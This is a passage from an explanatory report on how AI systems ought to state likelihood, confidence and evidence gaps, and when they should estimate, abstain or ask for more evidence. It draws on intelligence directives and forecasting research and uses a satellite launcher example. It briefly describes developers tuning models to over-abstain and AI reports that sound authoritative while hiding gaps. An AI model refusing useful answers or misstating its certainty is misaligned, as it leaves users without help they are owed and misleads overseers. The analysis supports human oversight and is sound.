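ODNI also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In "We have low confidence that a launcher is probably absent," a reader could take "low confidence" as a second hedge on "probably" and conclude that a launcher is probably there. Two sentences avoid this: "A launcher is probably absent. We have low confidence in this judgment, because cloud hid 60% of the site."

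Senior officials complained that assessments were confusing when they mixed likelihood and confidence, so in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered separate statements of each in the President's Daily Brief and in National Intelligence Council products. The 2015 directive extended this rule to all agencies.

Neither country's standard seems to have changed since early 2025. *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list on ODNI's archived website, still included Directive 203 in July 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' independent list of the same name still dated it 2 January 2015. ODNI has since made technical amendments, but they concern training and the official who handles complaints about analysis. More changes could follow, because ODNI's list carries a notice that all intelligence policies are under review. The UK government published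 its current guidance on 24 March 2025 and had not updated it by June 2026.

### Separating information, assumptions and judgments

Kent's essay opens with an officer describing a foreign airfield from aerial photographs. The officer makes three remarks that can sound equally solid in a briefing, but the evidence for them differs. The first is that the airfield has a new runway 10,000 feet long, which the camera recorded. The second is that the airfield is "almost certainly" military, which the officer infers from signs such as the aircraft parked there. The third is that its owners will probably improve it sooner or later. There is almost no evidence for that, and the owners may not have decided yet.

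Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments. Underlying information is what the sources provide, an assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it, and where appropriate they should name indicators that would change the judgment if detected.

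An AI system needs to separate information from judgment more strictly than a person might expect. "The system detected no launcher on the visible ground" is information, but "There is no launcher on the visible ground" is a judgment, because the system in the example misses one in ten launchers in plain view. If the second sentence appears under the heading "evidence", the next user will mistake a conclusion for an observation.

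Headings alone do not prove that a writer has made these distinctions. ODNI has evaluators rate intelligence products against its standards, but van Gelder, a member of the SWARM Project research group, has described problems with this method. In the group's research, one person's ratings were unreliable, although combining three people's independent ratings gave reasonable consistency. Raters also said the method seemed to encourage box-ticking. A tired rater might check that a report distinguishes assumptions from judgments without working out whether it does so correctly.

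AI reports make this problem worse, because a language model can easily produce a page with all the right headings. An overseer auditing such reports should check whether individual sentences are under the right heading. Software can check some sentences, for instance by comparing the reported share of ground under cloud with the image file.

### The dispute over confidence levels

Many analysts and their readers disagree about what a confidence level means. In 2024, ODNI released a paper in which researchers at the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence officers, called for agencies to refine or replace confidence levels. The paper only covers information up to April 2019, but the 2015 version of the directive the researchers criticised is still in force.

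Their main complaint is that the directive never defined the confidence levels. The 2007 version required analysts to give their level of confidence and explain its basis, but did not define "high", "moderate" and "low". The 2015 version lists some things that confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but not how much of each an analyst needs for "high".

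Agencies filled the gap in different ways. Most agreed on three levels, and all gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception. At the cloudy site, an agency that looked mainly at the source might choose "moderate", because the satellite is reliable and the visible part of the image is sharp. An agency that also considered the assumptions and the potential for deception might choose "low", because the estimate depends on where the crew parks and the crew may be hiding.

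The university's researchers also found that analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in most products, but did not report how often this happened. If analysts do use "moderate" for almost everything, readers learn almost nothing from it, and an AI model that learned from their reports would probably do the same.

The levels also overlap with likelihood, because the same sources and assumptions affect both. In the researchers' example of two imaginary countries, an analyst can plausibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, with low confidence, because an analyst with such weak evidence has no grounds for near certainty.

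The example suggests that confidence levels are most useful for likelihoods near the middle of the scale, because these can rest on either strong or weak evidence. An estimate of 97% already implies strong grounds, if the analyst has reasoned well. Developers could catch errors by making software flag any report that combines a likelihood above 95% or below 5% with low confidence.

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq shows how little protection undefined confidence levels give. It sorted its main judgments into high, moderate and low confidence without explaining the terms. Under high confidence, it listed the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but the search after the invasion found no stockpiles. It also listed under high confidence the claim that US intelligence was not detecting parts of Iraq's weapons programmes. Failing to detect something is a collection gap, which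 is normally a reason for less confidence, and high confidence in this claim required assuming that the undetected parts existed. Under moderate confidence, the estimate listed the judgment that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009, which applied a likelihood and a confidence level to the same claim.

With clear definitions, the writers might have had to explain the basis for their high confidence in that estimate, and readers could then have challenged it. The definitions would not have corrected the sources behind the estimate.

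The university's researchers set out four options:

- reinforce: keep the levels, and give every agency the same definitions after a trial that is allowed to fail
- refine: keep the idea but rebuild it, because agencies may have borrowed it from statistics without the formulas that gave it meaning
- replace: find another way to express uncertainty
- do nothing

They doubted that better guidance would be enough, because it assumes the idea behind confidence levels is sound. Years of revised guidance had not settled the argument. They did not choose a single option, and asked readers for their views.

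In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability that a judgment was valid and letters for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but it later dropped the experiment. A team building one AI system has an easier task than the agency had then or a committee of agencies has today, because it can write a single definition and make the software apply it every time.

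### The case for keeping confidence levels

The best defence of confidence levels is that they can show how far new information might move a judgment. Friedman and Zeckhauser make this argument in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), where they divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ about the estimate, and how much the estimate would change in response to new information. In their experiments, each part had its own effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions.

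Responsiveness matters because new evidence can change two estimates of 22% by different amounts. Suppose the sky over the cloudy site will clear within hours and any launcher there will stay put. If the system then sees no launcher in a clear image, the estimate falls from 22% to about 3%. This is lower than the 4% in the last section because it combines the clear image with the cloudy one. If the system reports a launcher, the estimate rises above 80%, even if the system raises a false alarm at one in 20 empty sites.

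Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a launcher will be at another site on a certain day next month. Launchers appeared there in 22 of 100 clear images taken on different days over the past year. One more image would change the record to 22 or 23 out of 101, so the estimate would stay close to 22%. A commander might well wait a few hours for the clear image of the first site, but would gain almost nothing by waiting for one more image of the second.

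Responsiveness can mislead when reported alone. If no satellite will pass over the cloudy site for a week, the 22% estimate is unlikely to change before then, but only because nobody can check it. Calling that "high confidence" would be a mistake. An AI report is therefore more useful if it gives the three parts separately. For the cloudy site, it might list a reliable satellite with 60% of the ground unseen, a range of 22% to 30% depending on where the crew parks, and a possible change to about 3% or above 80% after one clear image.

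Similarly, under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), analysts should use the Probability Yardstick to express likelihood and a separate method to state the quality of the information and analysis. Where appropriate, they should also identify collection opportunities, such as the clear image, that would alter their uncertainty.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's definition also makes part of analytic confidence testable. Developers can record each estimate with its confidence level, then measure how much the next piece of evidence changed the estimate. If estimates marked "high" change as much as those marked "low", the levels are not a useful guide to how much new information could change an estimate.

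### How accurate stated likelihoods are

These distinctions matter mainly when analysts' likelihoods are clearly better than guesses. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes compared the probabilities stated in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports with what happened. The forecasts did very well at calibration and at separating events that occurred from those that did not. Senior analysts were better than junior analysts at separating the two.

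The main error was underconfidence: the analysts gave probabilities too close to 50%. For example, if events that analysts rate at 75% happen 90% of the time, the analysts know more than their forecasts convey. Underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy. But the analysts rarely chose probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they were not using "about even" to avoid making a judgment. Mandel and Barnes found that mathematically adjusting the forecasts away from 50% removed much of the underconfidence.

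The result supports giving probabilities in intelligence reports, but it comes from one country's analysts and doesn't show that an AI model would have the same fault. An overconfident model would need the opposite adjustment, and developers can find out which adjustment a model needs only by checking its past estimates. The study also doesn't settle the dispute over confidence levels, because it measured likelihoods.

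A report can lose accuracy when it replaces numerical probabilities with words. Friedman and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts into groups that matched common verbal scales, including the terms recommended for US intelligence analysts, and then scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or on questions about the near future.

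The launcher example shows how such a loss arises. Suppose a system correctly puts the chance of a launcher at 22% for each of 100 cloudy sites, but reports only "unlikely". A reader who takes the middle of that band, 32.5%, will expect about 33 launchers instead of 22. A reader with only a few search teams to divide between these sites and others could then send too many of them to the wrong places.

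In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst proposes using four probability bands instead of seven. The analyst has written and edited thousands of assessments, and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The analyst argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that analysts would be more willing to use a simpler scale.

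The tournament evidence suggests that the former analyst is wrong about accuracy, at least for forecasters who practise giving numbers. The former analyst may still be right about use, since a scale doesn't help if people ignore it. But software can apply seven bands as easily as four and can also print the number, so an AI system has little reason to accept the loss from rounding. The former analyst calls anything under 30% "unlikely", which would group the cloudy site at 22% with the clear site at 4%. On the directive's scale, the cloudy site is "unlikely" and the clear site is "almost no chance".

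Precise numbers help only if they are accurate. A model that gives a 22.4% chance of a launcher at sites where launchers are found half the time is less accurate than an analyst who says "about even". Developers need to test a model's calibration before letting it report probabilities to a decimal place.

### Reports that no person has written

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) already circulates intelligence produced entirely by machine. *'No human hands'* (Freedberg, 2025) reported in June that the agency had begun using a standard template to label these products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know that a machine had made a product so that they could assess it and perhaps ask more questions.

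The template gives more detail than a simple warning, including a matrix that shows which steps a machine carried out, such as interpreting the image or sending out the product. Software fills in the matrix from information about each product. The agency did not release the template.

From what Whitworth described, the label shows who or what made a product, but not how well the evidence supports it. A machine could produce one report from ten clear images and another from a single cloudy one, and both would carry the same label. A poorly supported report by a human analyst would carry none. A reader who distrusts everything with the label would discard some good reports and might trust some bad ones without it.

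A standard that ODNI issued in December 2024 covers how US intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reports and services, including models that classify objects, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. It also includes guidance on assessing the credibility of sources. A citation lets a reader trace a claim back to a model, which is useful when several reports rest on the same one, but it doesn't give the likelihood that the claim is true.

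Pierson explains that the limited doctrine for models' confidence scores affects how agencies use AI. Without rules for how a machine's confidence, uncertainty and errors carry through into finished reports, organisations fall back on manual review and restrict what the AI may do. Pierson regards this as sensible risk management, but thinks it will continue until the doctrine changes.

A score can change meaning as it moves through a report. Suppose a model draws a box around a vehicle and labels it "launcher" with a score of 0.90. An analyst looks up 90% in the directive's table and writes "very likely a launcher". A busy reader remembers this as "high confidence". The original score may not have been a measure of either likelihood or confidence. If haze has raised the false alarm rate to 20%, as in the last section, fewer than half of the system's launcher reports at cloudy sites are correct,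 whatever their scores.

A developer can prevent the first mistake by testing how often labels scored 0.90 are correct at each level of image quality, and using only those results to convert the score to a likelihood. The developer can prevent the second by giving analytic confidence its own field and ensuring that the software never copies the score into it.

Polished writing adds to the danger. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that some AI products now reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, so there may be nobody to add a caveat that the model left out.

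### A model report on the launcher

Suppose an AI system writes this about the cloudy site: "Imagery indicates with 78% confidence that the site is likely clear of launchers." The sentence has several faults, even though it sounds careful.

"Imagery indicates" hides that the estimate also depends on past reporting. The 78% is the probability that no launcher is present, so it is a likelihood and not a level of analytic confidence. "Likely" hedges the same judgment again. "Clear" suggests that the whole site was visible, when only 40% of the ground was. The wording also leaves out what would settle the question.

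The same judgment takes six lines when each kind of statement has its own place:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The system detected no launcher on the 40% of the site in view in one visible-light image from this morning (level 5). In tests on similar images, it detected 90% of launchers in view. Past reporting put the chance of a launcher at 30% before the image arrived. |
| Gap | Cloud hid the other 60% of the site. |
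| Assumption | A launcher is equally likely to stand anywhere on the site. If the crew always parks under cloud, the likelihood below should be 30%. |
| Likelihood | It is unlikely (about 22%) that a launcher was at the site this morning. |
| Confidence | Low. The judgment depends on a single image of less than half the site and on an untested assumption about parking. |
| What would change the judgment | A clear level 5 image today. If the system detected no launcher in it, the likelihood would fall to about 3%. If it detected one, the likelihood would rise above 80%. |

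The likelihood line gives the chance that a launcher is present, because that is what a commander needs to prepare for. The estimate is for this morning, when the satellite took the image, so anyone who reads the report tomorrow will need a new one. The last line is based on the assumption that any launcher stays put until the second image.

The confidence line gives reasons as well as a level, so readers who disagree about what "low" means can still see what evidence the system had and what it assumed. An agency that trusts its knowledge of where launchers park could also disagree with the level itself and raise it to "moderate" without changing the likelihood.

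Directive 203 also requires analysts to explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones or agrees with them, and a system that issues repeated reports should do the same. If yesterday's report gave 30% and today's gives 22%, the system should add that the estimate fell because it saw no launcher on the visible ground. Otherwise, a reader might think a launcher had driven away.

The lines also have to stay together. Kent recalled that his office once had to produce tables about how another country might divide its nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. In case the tables became separated from the written warnings, the office printed a red notice across them telling readers not to use them without the warnings. This separation happens far more easily in software, where a dashboard may copy only the likelihood field. Developers can guard against it by allowing the 22%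 to be exported only with "60% of the site not seen" attached.

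## Deciding whether to estimate, abstain or ask for more evidence

The six-line report on the cloudy site gives a 22% chance of a launcher and the grounds for it, but some systems have to choose between "launcher", "no launcher" and no answer. Even a system that can report a probability may do harm with a poorly founded one. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal study of whether to answer or abstain to two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule compares the loss from a wrong answer with the loss from giving none.

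### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If an answer is right with probability q, answering scores q − (1 − q)L on average. This is better than abstaining only when q is greater than L / (1 + L), the answer threshold.

The system saw nothing at either site, but "no launcher" is right with a probability of about 0.78 at the cloudy site and about 0.96 at the site with a clear sky.

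| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer threshold | Cloudy site (0.78) | Clear site (0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | answers | answers |
| 3 | 0.75 | answers | answers |
| 9 | 0.90 | abstains | answers |
| 99 | 0.99 | abstains | abstains |

Answering at the cloudy site scores 0.14 on average with a penalty of 3. With the same evidence and a penalty of 9, it scores −1.15 on average, so the system does better to abstain.

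The penalties can also differ between errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, wrongly answering "no launcher" loses 9 points, and wrongly answering "launcher" loses 1. The system should then answer "no launcher" if the chance of a launcher is below 10%, answer "launcher" if it is above 50%, and abstain in between.

Choosing the penalties is harder than applying the rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the penalty for abstaining is difficult to state when it has different units from the penalty for an error. For example, an abstention might take an hour of an analyst's time, while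 an error might lead to deaths.

Designers can avoid assigning a penalty to abstention by limiting the share of answers that may be wrong, then having the system answer as many cases as that allows. They can also fix the share of cases it answers and minimise the errors, which is useful when people can process only a limited number of declined cases. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the system answers the cases with the lowest expected error, up to some cutoff.

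However, a system can meet a limit on its average error rate and still give unreliable answers in some cases. Suppose it has seen no launcher at 50 clear sites and 50 cloudy ones. Answering "no launcher" would be wrong at about 4% of the clear sites and 22% of the cloudy ones. If overseers allow 13% of answers to be wrong, the system can answer at every site, because the average is just under 13%. But each answer about a cloudy site still has a 22% chance of being wrong. If the limit is 10%, the system can answer at all the clear sites and about half of the cloudy ones. Since the cloudy sites are all alike, it would have to choose among them at random.

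Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they can't be known exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimates are inaccurate. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. With a penalty of 3, for example, the system can answer "no launcher" whether the chance of a launcher is 4% or 22%, because both are below the 25% threshold.

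### A reader with costs of their own

Chow's rule scores the answer but doesn't account for what the reader does with it. Suppose a commander can move a convoy away from the site, which incurs a loss of 25 but protects the convoy completely. If the convoy stays and there is a launcher, the loss is 100.

If the chance of a launcher is p, the average loss from staying is 100p and the loss from moving is always 25, so the commander should move when p is above 0.25. Weather forecasters use the same rule, that it is worth preparing whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits the rule to Thompson in 1952.

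If the system reports its estimate of 0.215, this commander stays, with an expected loss of 21.5. If it abstains, the commander relies on past reporting, which put the chance at 0.30, and moves, with a loss of 25. Abstaining therefore increases the expected loss by 3.5, so a designer who chose a penalty of 9 to be careful would have made the commander worse off.

Other readers have different costs. The next table gives the expected loss for three commanders who each stand to lose 100, if the true chance of a launcher is 0.215.

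| Cost of moving | After "no launcher" | After "about 22%" | After an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.5 (stays) | 10 (moves) | 10 (moves) |
| 25 | 21.5 (stays) | 21.5 (stays) | 25 (moves) |
| 50 | 21.5 (stays) | 21.5 (stays) | 21.5 (stays) |

The plain answer harms the commander who loses little by moving, and the abstention harms the one whose threshold lies between 0.215 and 0.30. The estimate is never worse than either, provided that it is sound and the commander uses it correctly.

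Forecasters measure this benefit as relative economic value, which is 0 for a forecast no more useful than the event's usual frequency and 1 for a perfect forecast. For the commander, moving costs 25, and relying on past reporting alone also costs an average of 25 per site. With perfect knowledge, the average would be 7.5, because the commander would move only at the 30% of sites that hold a launcher. With the system's reports, it is about 21.9 under 60% cloud and 9.75 under a clear sky, including sites where the system sees a launcher. The relative economic value is therefore about 0.18 for cloudy images and 0.87 for clear ones.

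The figure changes with the reader's costs, so forecasters calculate it for many ratios of cost to loss. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes a model for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, reports it for ratios between 0 and 1. Developers of an image system could do the same before deciding how often the system should abstain.

### What a second image is worth

The commander may also be able to wait for a clear image. Suppose any launcher stays where it is and the system again spots 90% of launchers in view. Of 1,000 sites like the cloudy one, about 215 hold a launcher. The system spots 194 of these in the new images, and the commander moves at each, for a loss of 25. It misses the other 21, for a loss of 100 each. The average loss per site falls from 21.5 to about 7, so waiting is worthwhile if it adds less than about 14.5 to the loss.

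The image is useful only if it arrives in time for the commander to move the convoy. If there is an even chance that it will come too late, it is worth only about 7, so the commander should decide without it if the satellite company charges 10.

The same image is worth about 6 to the commander who can move for 10 and about 10 to the one who can move for 50. It is worth most to a reader whose threshold is close to the current estimate, because new evidence can easily change their decision. Someone who could move for 2 would gain nothing from it, because even if the clear image showed no launcher, the remaining chance of about 3% would still justify moving.

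According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, learning new information has positive expected value. That doesn't justify a system that always asks for more, because images cost money and people can die during the wait. Even without information about the reader's budget or the harm a delay would cause, a system can help the reader decide whether to wait by reporting how long the image would take and how much it could change the estimate.

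### The case for estimating

A probability lets each reader apply their own threshold. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% chance of rain. People who can protect themselves for less than 10% of the loss they would otherwise suffer should do so, and the rest should not. The forecaster doesn't need to know who is in which group. A system that abstains below a fixed threshold makes one decision for all of them, usually without information about their possible losses.

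ODNI's Directive 203 also supports estimating. Under its accuracy standard, analysts should present every judgment that would be useful to their customers, and should not avoid difficult judgments to protect their own records. The standard does not require a number where there are no grounds for one, since it bases accuracy on "the information available and known information gaps".

The rule also applies to AI systems. A developer that loses customers after each visible mistake by its model has a reason to make the model abstain more than users would like. An unhelpful abstention is less likely to make the news than a wrong answer, even when it does the user more harm.

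Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that experts owe decision makers a candid account of what they do and don't know. It warns that decision makers may act with exaggerated confidence to win a debate, or with exaggerated hesitancy to avoid responsibility. An abstention without reasons would give a hesitant official an excuse to do nothing. An estimate that states its gaps makes that harder, because the official has to explain why a 22% chance did or did not justify moving the convoy.

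The case for estimating is strongest when the probability has a sound basis, readers keep the uncertainty in mind, and a person can question the estimate before anyone acts on it, but each of these conditions can fail.

### When the probability is unfounded

The 22% estimate depends on the 30% chance from past reporting. Suppose those reports are so thin that the chance beforehand could be anything from 10% to 60%. The same formula then gives a result between about 7% and 49%, which includes the commander's 25% threshold. The commander should stay if the chance beforehand was below about 34% and move if it was above, but nobody can tell which from the reports, and giving only the 22% figure would hide that uncertainty.

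A system in this position should report the range and the reason for it: "The chance of a launcher is between about 7% and 49%. The range is this wide because past reports don't establish how often launchers use sites like this." A commander with fresh information about such sites can then narrow the range. The commander whose threshold for moving is 50% can already decide, because the whole range is below that. A clear image could settle the question for the commander whose threshold is 25%. If it showed no launcher, the range would fall to between about 1% and 9%.

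A range can also confuse the person who has to act on it. In spring 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) describes a meeting where President Obama heard estimates from 30% or 40% up to 95%. Obama reportedly complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion", and eventually put the odds at about fifty-fifty.

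Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that when someone is choosing between actions, a range of probabilities always implies a single number. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble and can choose one of two urns. In one, 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other 80%, but you don't know which is which. Your chance of winning is 60%. Similarly, an official who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally plausible should act as if the chance were 60%. In an interview for KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Friedman said that analysts should have given Obama a weighted average of their views and a clear statement of their confidence. He argued that by settling on 50%, Obama implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates.

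In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay disputes this reading of Obama's remark and emphasises that Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama later said the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty" instead of providing more useful information.

In the launcher example, averaging works only if someone can justify the weights. If every starting chance from 10% to 60% is equally plausible, the average is 35%, which falls to about 26% once the system sees no launcher. That is just high enough for the commander to move, whereas the original starting chance of 30% led the commander to stay. The decision now depends on weights that nobody has evidence for. A commander who has to act immediately can't avoid choosing some weights, but the system shouldn't present its own choice of weights as a finding.

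Software also has to average the starting chances before updating on the image, which gives 26%. Taking the midpoint of the updated figures, 7% and 49%, gives 28%. This is too high because it weights both starting chances equally, even though the system is more likely to see nothing at sites that rarely hold launchers, so seeing nothing is evidence for the lower starting chances.

### The philosophical dispute over ranges

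Philosophers disagree about whether a perfectly rational person could have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who uses single probabilities might assign 50% to heads for both, and those figures wouldn't show that there is far more evidence about the first coin. The philosopher James Joyce and others would use a range for the second coin, possibly from 0 to 100%.

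Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, objects that such ranges give no acceptable guide to action. Suppose someone's probability of rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Elga offers them two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Together they guarantee a gain of $5. But each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so the person may feel free to refuse both. Elga considers this irrational, because accepting both would have been better whether or not it rained.

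Evaluating each bet at the midpoint of the range would avoid the problem, but Elga replies that this makes the range pointless, since the person still needs an exact number. In a later correction, Elga accepted Moss's point that the rule is even worse, because it can produce bets that no rational person with precise probabilities would make.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Other philosophers have pointed to a decision rule for probability ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the 50% figures for the two coins still differ in how much new evidence could change them, since one more toss could change the figure a lot for the unknown coin but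 not for the other.

An AI report doesn't need to settle this dispute, because readers who want a single number can supply their own weights for the range.

### When readers drop the hedge

A commander in a hurry may read "unlikely (about 22%)" as "no launcher". This makes no difference to the commander who loses 25 by moving, who stays in either case. But the commander who loses 10 by moving should move, and staying because of the misreading raises the expected loss from 10 to 21.5. An abstention would have been safer for this commander, who would then have moved based on past reporting.

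Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds this kind of behaviour to the cost-loss model as a compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning. Suppose the chance of a launcher is 50%, moving costs 25 and the system warns everyone to move. The expected loss per person is 25 if everyone moves, but 35 if only 60% do. Roulston and Smith argue that evaluating a forecast's value to society requires considering how people respond to it.

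Developers can use a similar calculation to compare estimates with abstentions. Suppose that half of the readers can move for 10 and half for 25. An estimate leaves each reader in the second group 3.5 better off than an abstention would. It leaves readers in the first group 11.5 worse off if they drop the hedge, and makes no difference to them otherwise. Estimating is therefore better on average if fewer than about 30% of the first group drop the hedge. Developers can measure that share by showing reports to typical readers and asking what they would do.

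If too many readers disregard the hedge, developers should try changing the wording before they make the system abstain. The report could add advice next to the likelihood, such as "move the convoy if moving it would cause little disruption". For readers whose losses from each kind of mistake are known, the system can also report whether the estimate is above or below their threshold for acting.

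### When software acts on the answer

Software that acts on a system's output will take the uncertainty into account if its designers have given it the probability and the harm from each kind of error. It can apply a threshold of 0.25 to every estimate more consistently than any commander would. That consistency also means it will repeat a mistake in the estimate in every decision.

Suppose a program decides whether to move convoys near 1,000 cloudy sites where the system detected no launcher. It assumes each site had a 30% chance of a launcher before the search, lowers that to 22% afterward, and leaves every convoy in place. If the chance before the search was 40%, the correct figure afterward is about 30%, and the program should have moved them all. The mistake adds about 4.9 to the loss at each site, or 4,900 in total. A person handling one site might make the same error, but people handling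 different sites are more likely to notice that launchers keep turning up.

An abstention can be just as dangerous in software, because a badly designed program may read an empty probability field as zero and treat the site as safe. Designers have to specify what the program does when it receives an abstention or a range that includes its threshold. For a convoy, the default might be to fall back on past reporting, or to stop and ask a person.

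How probable a judgment must be before someone acts on it also depends on the action. Moving a convoy harms nobody, so a modest probability can justify it. An attack is harder to justify, as a case in Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* shows. In 2007, the CIA director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on reports that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at a site called al-Kibar. Hayden was sure that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but the CIA could not find the programme's other parts, so he gave the judgment with low confidence. Bush replied that the policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and that low confidence made it difficult to justify claiming one. He decided not to strike.

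A simple comparison of expected losses would have depended mainly on the near certainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that in classical decision theory, the reliability of the evidence doesn't directly affect the choice. But many people think it is wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete evidence. A program that can trigger a harmful action therefore needs to require sufficiently good evidence as well as a high probability.

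### An ordered procedure

Designers and overseers can work through the questions below in order, since answering an early one can make later ones unnecessary. For example, if a clear image will arrive within minutes, they don't need to choose a threshold for the cloudy one.

1. Can better evidence arrive in time? If it can, and is worth more than it costs, the system should ask for it. It should send its gap record and its current estimate with the request, in case the evidence never comes.

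2. Would a less specific answer do? With a penalty of 9, the system has to abstain on whether the whole site is free of launchers. But "there is no launcher on the visible 40%" is right with a probability of about 0.99, so the system can give that answer. It may be all that a driver needs to know before crossing the visible part.

3. Is the system's calibration known under these conditions? Tests on clear images don't establish how often the system is right about cloudy ones. In the tests by Ortiz, the model's median confidence score stayed at 0.9 when it received 6 video frames instead of 18. If developers have tested the system on similar evidence, it can report a likelihood based on those tests. If they haven't, it should describe what it observed and what it could not see, and give a range only if it can explain the limits. If it can't justify any useful range, it should abstain on the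 likelihood and give its reasons.

4. Who acts on the output? A person who knows the costs should get the probability or the range. If readers often drop the hedge, the report should lead with what the estimate means for their decision. If software acts on the output, its designers need to set a default for abstentions and for ranges that include the threshold. Where the action could harm someone, a person should check the evidence first.

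5. Who sets the threshold? If the output has to be a plain answer or an abstention, someone has to choose the penalty for an error. A developer who picks a threshold of 0.90 because it sounds strict has decided that a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right answer is good. The overseer should make that decision, after consulting the people who bear the losses.

Even a well-run service can easily neglect the fifth question. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, examined a tool that helps forecasters at the UK Met Office decide when to warn of severe weather. The tool combines the likelihood and impact of the weather in a table, but the table was not based on stated losses from false alarms or missed storms. They built an alternative from explicit losses for a typical user, using rainfall data from Devon.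 The Met Office tool issued fewer high-level warnings than this alternative, so it may not suit risk-averse people.

Forecasters and users also have different stakes. Forecasters may fear that false alarms will lose them the public's trust, while a householder may care more about a flood that comes without warning. Economou and colleagues argue that an agency is "on shaky ground" if it can't quantify the losses it uses to set its warnings and open them to outside scrutiny. An overseer can hold an AI developer to the same standard by asking for the penalty used to set each threshold, the reasons for that penalty and the name of whoever approved it.

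## How current AI models behave when evidence is degraded or missing

Before developers choose an answer threshold, they need to know whether their system becomes less confident as its evidence gets worse. Researchers have tested this by removing evidence, from a few video frames to an entire image, and comparing the models' answers before and after. The newest model in the image tests below is GPT-5.4, from early 2026, and many are older. The exact rates may not apply to the stronger models released since.

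### Fewer frames from a video

Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, split equally between what was in the video, the order of events, and how or why something happened. The model answered each question once with up to 18 frames and once with 6. It gave a confidence score each time, and software discarded any answer that scored below a threshold.

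| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Mean confidence score with no threshold | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Median confidence score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answer rate with a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate with a threshold of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

With 18 frames, the threshold removed more than half of the errors, but the model then answered fewer than two thirds of the questions. At a stricter threshold of 0.92, the error rate fell to 1.9%, and the model answered only 17.3% of the questions.

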